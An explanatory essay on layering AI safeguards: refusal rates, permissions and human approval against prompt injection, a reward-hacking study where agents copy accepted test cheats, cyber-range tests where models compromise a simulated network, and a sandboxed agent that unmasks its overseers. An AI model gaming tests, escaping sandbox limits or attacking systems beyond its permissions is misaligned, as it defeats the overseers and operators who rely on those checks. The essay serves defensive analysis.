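Whether a model has dangerous knowledge depends mostly on its provider, and further training can undo the provider's protections. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers can also try "machine unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after training, but attackers can restore the knowledge by training the model further. In October the UK AI Security Institute published a test of data filtering in open-weight protein models, which found the filtering effective but not necessarily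 durable against such retraining. An operator that hosts a filtered model should therefore restrict who can retrain it, using an operating control to preserve a model-level one.

Runtime safeguards can also make up for imperfect refusals. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of jailbreak attempts related to cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. If the attempts were independent, a user who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider banned the account after three attempts, that chance would be 23%, although the user may open another account.

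### What the layers are worth together

As an invented example, suppose an attacker sends an email agent 500 hidden instructions and the model has a 1% chance of obeying each one. The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − 0.99^*k*, gives a 99.3% chance that it obeys at least one.

An obeyed instruction does harm only if the agent can carry it out. If permissions let 2% of obeyed instructions do harm, each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing damage, and the chance of at least one harmful success falls to 9.5%. If a human approver then stops 80% of the remaining harmful actions, that chance falls to 2.0%.

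In general, let *a* be the share of instructions that the model obeys, *b* the share of those that the permissions let through, and *c* the share of those that the approver misses. The chance of at least one harmful success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *abc*)^*k*.

When the risk is small, it is close to *kabc*, so halving any one of the three shares roughly halves it. An operator can therefore work on whichever layer is cheapest to improve.

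| Invented case, 500 attempts | Chance of harm per attempt | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance only | 1% | 99.3% |
| Trained resistance and permissions | 0.02% | 9.5% |
| Trained resistance, permissions and approval | 0.004% | 2.0% |
| Permissions and approval, but the model obeys everything | 0.4% | 87% |
| All three, but the attacker knows which harmful actions the permissions allow | 0.2% | 63% |
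| All three, but the approver stops only 30% of what gets that far | 0.014% | 6.8% |

The fourth row shows that the choice of model matters even with good permissions. With the same permissions and the same approver, the result is 2% for a resistant model and 87% for one that obeys every instruction.

### How the layers fail together

The 2.0% figure assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning an instruction that fools the model is no more likely than any other to get past the permissions or the approver. Like the earlier formula, it also assumes that the attempts are independent.

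The example assumes that 98% of obeyed instructions do no harm because they ask for things the agent cannot do. Attackers can easily break this assumption by finding out what the agent can do and asking only for that, which raises the risk to 63%. But if the agent cannot take any harmful action, the risk stays at zero after any number of attempts. Removing the last dangerous permission therefore reduces the risk much more than removing most of them.

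The approver's mistakes may also be less independent of the model's than the arithmetic implies. A message convincing enough to fool the model, such as a well-forged invoice, may convince a tired employee too. In the last row of the table, an approver who would catch 80% of ordinary bad requests catches only 30% of these.

Sharing equipment also weakens the controls. Suppose one gateway enforces both the permissions and the approvals, and there is a 3% chance that it is misconfigured and enforces neither. The total risk is then 0.03 × 99.3% + 0.97 × 2.0%, or about 4.9%, more than double the original figure. Most of this risk now comes from the gateway, so a better approver would reduce it only slightly. Running the two checks on separate systems would reduce it more.

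Controls can also work as designed and still fail as a group. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard analysis methods from industries such as aviation to an AI coding agent inside a generic frontier company reconstructed from public documents. Its concerns include a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to respond to an agent that acts far faster, and reviewers who check each code change separately, so nobody checks the combined effect. An allow list can weaken in the same way, because each new exception looks harmless. In the invented example, if a year of exceptions raised the share of harmful instructions that get through from 2% to 4%, the risk would double without any control breaking. The analysis illustrates what such methods can find and is not evidence about any particular company.

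Model-level safety can obstruct operational security. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Hugging Face reported that guardrails on frontier models blocked its responders' analysis of the July break-in. The paper treats this as preliminary because it comes from the company's own account. Filters may not distinguish an attacker's request to explain attack code from a victim's. Operators should find out before an incident which model will answer their security team's questions.

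### Agents that check each other's work

In their joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. They also warn that one compromised agent can spread false information and exploit other agents' trust. Researchers can measure whether a second agent counts as an independent layer of protection.

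*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

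Agents working alone rarely cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If two agents each cheated 4% of the time independently, both would cheat on 0.16% of problems. If the second sees the first's accepted cheat, both would cheat on 3.8% of problems (0.04 × 0.94), more than 20 times as many.

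Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated too. The record contained a method for passing a test they could not pass honestly. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

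The reviewer therefore worked well as a gate, but letting other agents read the work it rejected caused damage. An operator could hide rejected work from the other agents, though Vaid leaves testing whether this helps to future research. Warnings work better when they come early. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

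These rates come from unusual conditions. Every problem was impossible to pass honestly, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so training makes a large difference. But Vaid cites a study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A checker from a different provider may well make different mistakes than the agent, but an operator should test the two together before counting the checker as a separate layer.

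### An attack on a network with layers missing

On 1 December AISI published a test that removed several layers at once. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps and that has no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate systems for the company's office, administration and research work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without any login to the company's systems, and had to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password.

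GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

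| Layer | In the Zero Energy test |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the attacking model | Off |
| Automated protection on each machine | On, apart from a Windows feature that guards stored credentials |
| People or AI responding to alerts | None |
| Patches | From before September 2026 |
| Barrier between the attacker's machine and internal services | Weakened by a router error |

The router error let the models make their connections look like they came from inside the network, so they never had to break in through its outer machines. AISI calls this starting point "assumed compromise". Many real intruders start from a similar position, with a stolen password or an infected laptop, but the test doesn't show that the models could have gained that access by themselves.

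Several layers were missing or weakened in every run, so the test can't show which of them would have changed the outcome. Hardening alone, with nobody responding to alerts, did not stop these models. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, warned that the result does not show that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help, because many are less secure than the simulation.

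Operators can rely less on safeguards on the attacker's model than on any other layer. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the frontier. At that point attackers will need neither a jailbreak nor an account that a provider could ban.

### The same networks with a defender

Fewer tests pit AI attackers against active defenders, and AISI has acknowledged that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. The closest comparison is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI attacker on the same four simulated networks with and without an AI defender. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the attacker and the defender. The attacker had an hour to collect hidden markers on the networks of 6 and 30 machines, and tried to take over machines on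 the other two.

| Network | No defender | AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 markers | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 markers | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in about 7 hours |

The results for the first two networks are the defenders' best, achieved with either an agent on every machine or one agent controlling all the machines. A single defender on one machine helped much less because the attacker went around it.

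The defenders got the perfect scores by setting the firewalls on the 30-machine network to refuse all traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A real company that did this would have stopped its own business along with the attack. The last row is also less impressive than it looks, because the attacker had about 48 hours over five sessions without a defender and only one seven-hour session with one. It took three machines in its first session without a defender, which lasted just over four hours.

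The technology company was compromised because two sensible measures worked against each other. The defender changed the administrators' passwords, and the monitoring system recorded the commands that changed them. But the defender had not changed that system's default login, so the attacker signed in, read the new passwords and took over the company's accounts. The attack took three times as long as it did when the company was undefended, and a human team might have noticed it in the extra eight hours.

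Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the defender a 30-minute head start, full administrator access and a map of the network. They ran most conditions only once. They also tested alias2-mini, a small defensive model from Alias Robotics, where several of them work. In the test on the company network, it detected the attacker sooner than Claude did but then locked itself out, and the attacker again compromised 11 machines. The attacker in these tests was also much older than Astra. The results therefore can't establish how Zero Energy would have ended with a defender present. They show that a defender can change the outcome for the same attacker on the same network, and that keeping the attacker out is too narrow a measure of success.

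A better measure also includes the disruption that defence causes. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) scored defenders on both attack damage and disruption over 134 simulated attacks. The automated defender that best limited attack damage also caused the most disruption, and human operators were the best at avoiding false alerts. This fits the usual division of labour in security teams, where, according to *BlueSTAR* (2026), software raises alerts and carries out reactive responses while people judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to make those judgements.

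### Three objections to relying on operating controls

The safeguards around a model can be brittle too. Ziosi and colleagues describe techniques that steer a model's behaviour while it is running as brittle, and find that they have yet to provide meaningful safety assurance. Guardrails can be too loose and let harm through, or too strict and block legitimate work. Monitoring reduces risk only if somebody acts on it in time. Brittleness is a serious problem for filters and steering, which have to judge meaning as the model does. It is less of a problem when an action is blocked by a missing permission, because the block doesn't depend on what a request means. But people configure permissions, and configuration errors contributed both to the summer's incidents and to the extra access in AISI's test. An operator can look for such errors by attempting a forbidden action and checking that it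 fails, which is much easier than testing every way to phrase a request.

Strict controls can use up the time that an agent saves. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 customer messages a day and saves three minutes on each, for a total of 50 hours (invented figures). If a person spends two minutes approving every reply, the approvals take 33 hours and leave a saving of 17. If people approve only the 50 replies that involve a refund or personal data, the approvals take less than two hours and the saving is 48. Controls can therefore use up much of the saving when they apply equally to every action, or when nearly every action is risky, as in changing a hospital's drug records. For such risky work, an operator may be able to justify only an agent that drafts changes for a person to make.

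The most serious objection is that capable models may get round the controls. In April AISI described putting an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and trying to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI had reported that Astra was far less likely than its predecessor to bypass safety restrictions. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right. An operator should not assume that a model that refuses more harmful requests will also stay within its limits during a long task.

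Operating controls vary in how much skill it takes to defeat them. A model can search for flaws in a sandbox or guess a password, but it can't use a credential that nobody created or reach a network that has no connection to its own. AISI ran all its Zero Energy evaluations with internet access turned off. Today's models also still fail against the hardest targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the elite category. A new model may solve them, so an operator should prefer removing a connection to guarding it. If the agent needs the connection, the operator depends more on the provider's safety training as models improve.

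### Who should be responsible

If operators can limit so much damage, providers may feel less pressure to train safer models. This worry grew after AI companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests over the summer. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says calling such agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told developers: "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

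Product safety engineers have long had reason to begin with the provider, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. They usually make the design itself safe first, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to the user. Ziosi and colleagues put measures for AI in a similar order, with changes to the training data and the model before safeguards around the model. They concede that the order is harder to justify for frontier AI, because developers can't yet predict which capabilities a change to the training data will reliably remove.

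The earlier arithmetic adds another reason. If 10,000 operators each faced the hypothetical 500 attempts with all three layers in place, about 200 of them would suffer harm. If the provider halved the share of instructions that its model obeys, from 1% to 0.5%, the number harmed would fall to about 100 without any work by the operators. An operator that halved the harm its own controls let through would protect only itself.

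The provider cannot set the operator's permissions, however, and a model trained to refuse every deletion would be useless for maintenance. Each party should therefore be responsible for what it can change. A provider should answer for a tendency that its model shows across all customers, and an operator for giving an agent access that its task did not need. In its August statement, the NCSC similarly calls for strong safeguards from the outset in both the development and the use of these systems.

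Many operators have less control than this rule assumes. A dental practice that buys a finished agent may have no setting to limit what the agent can access, in which case the vendor should be responsible for the missing control. The joint guide recommends products that by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which protects customers who never open the settings page.

Outsiders also need to know who inside a provider can act. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety documents identify someone who may expand a model's deployment but no one with matching authority to restrict it. Their finding covers only the public record, so someone may hold that authority without being identified there.

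OpenAI's published framework sets the point at which the company must do more. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber security if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from just a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out and had therefore scaled up testing of its safeguards. Narayan said that the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is likely to include rules on reporting AI incidents. If reports identified which layer failed, they would help operators decide whether to change a permission or switch providers.
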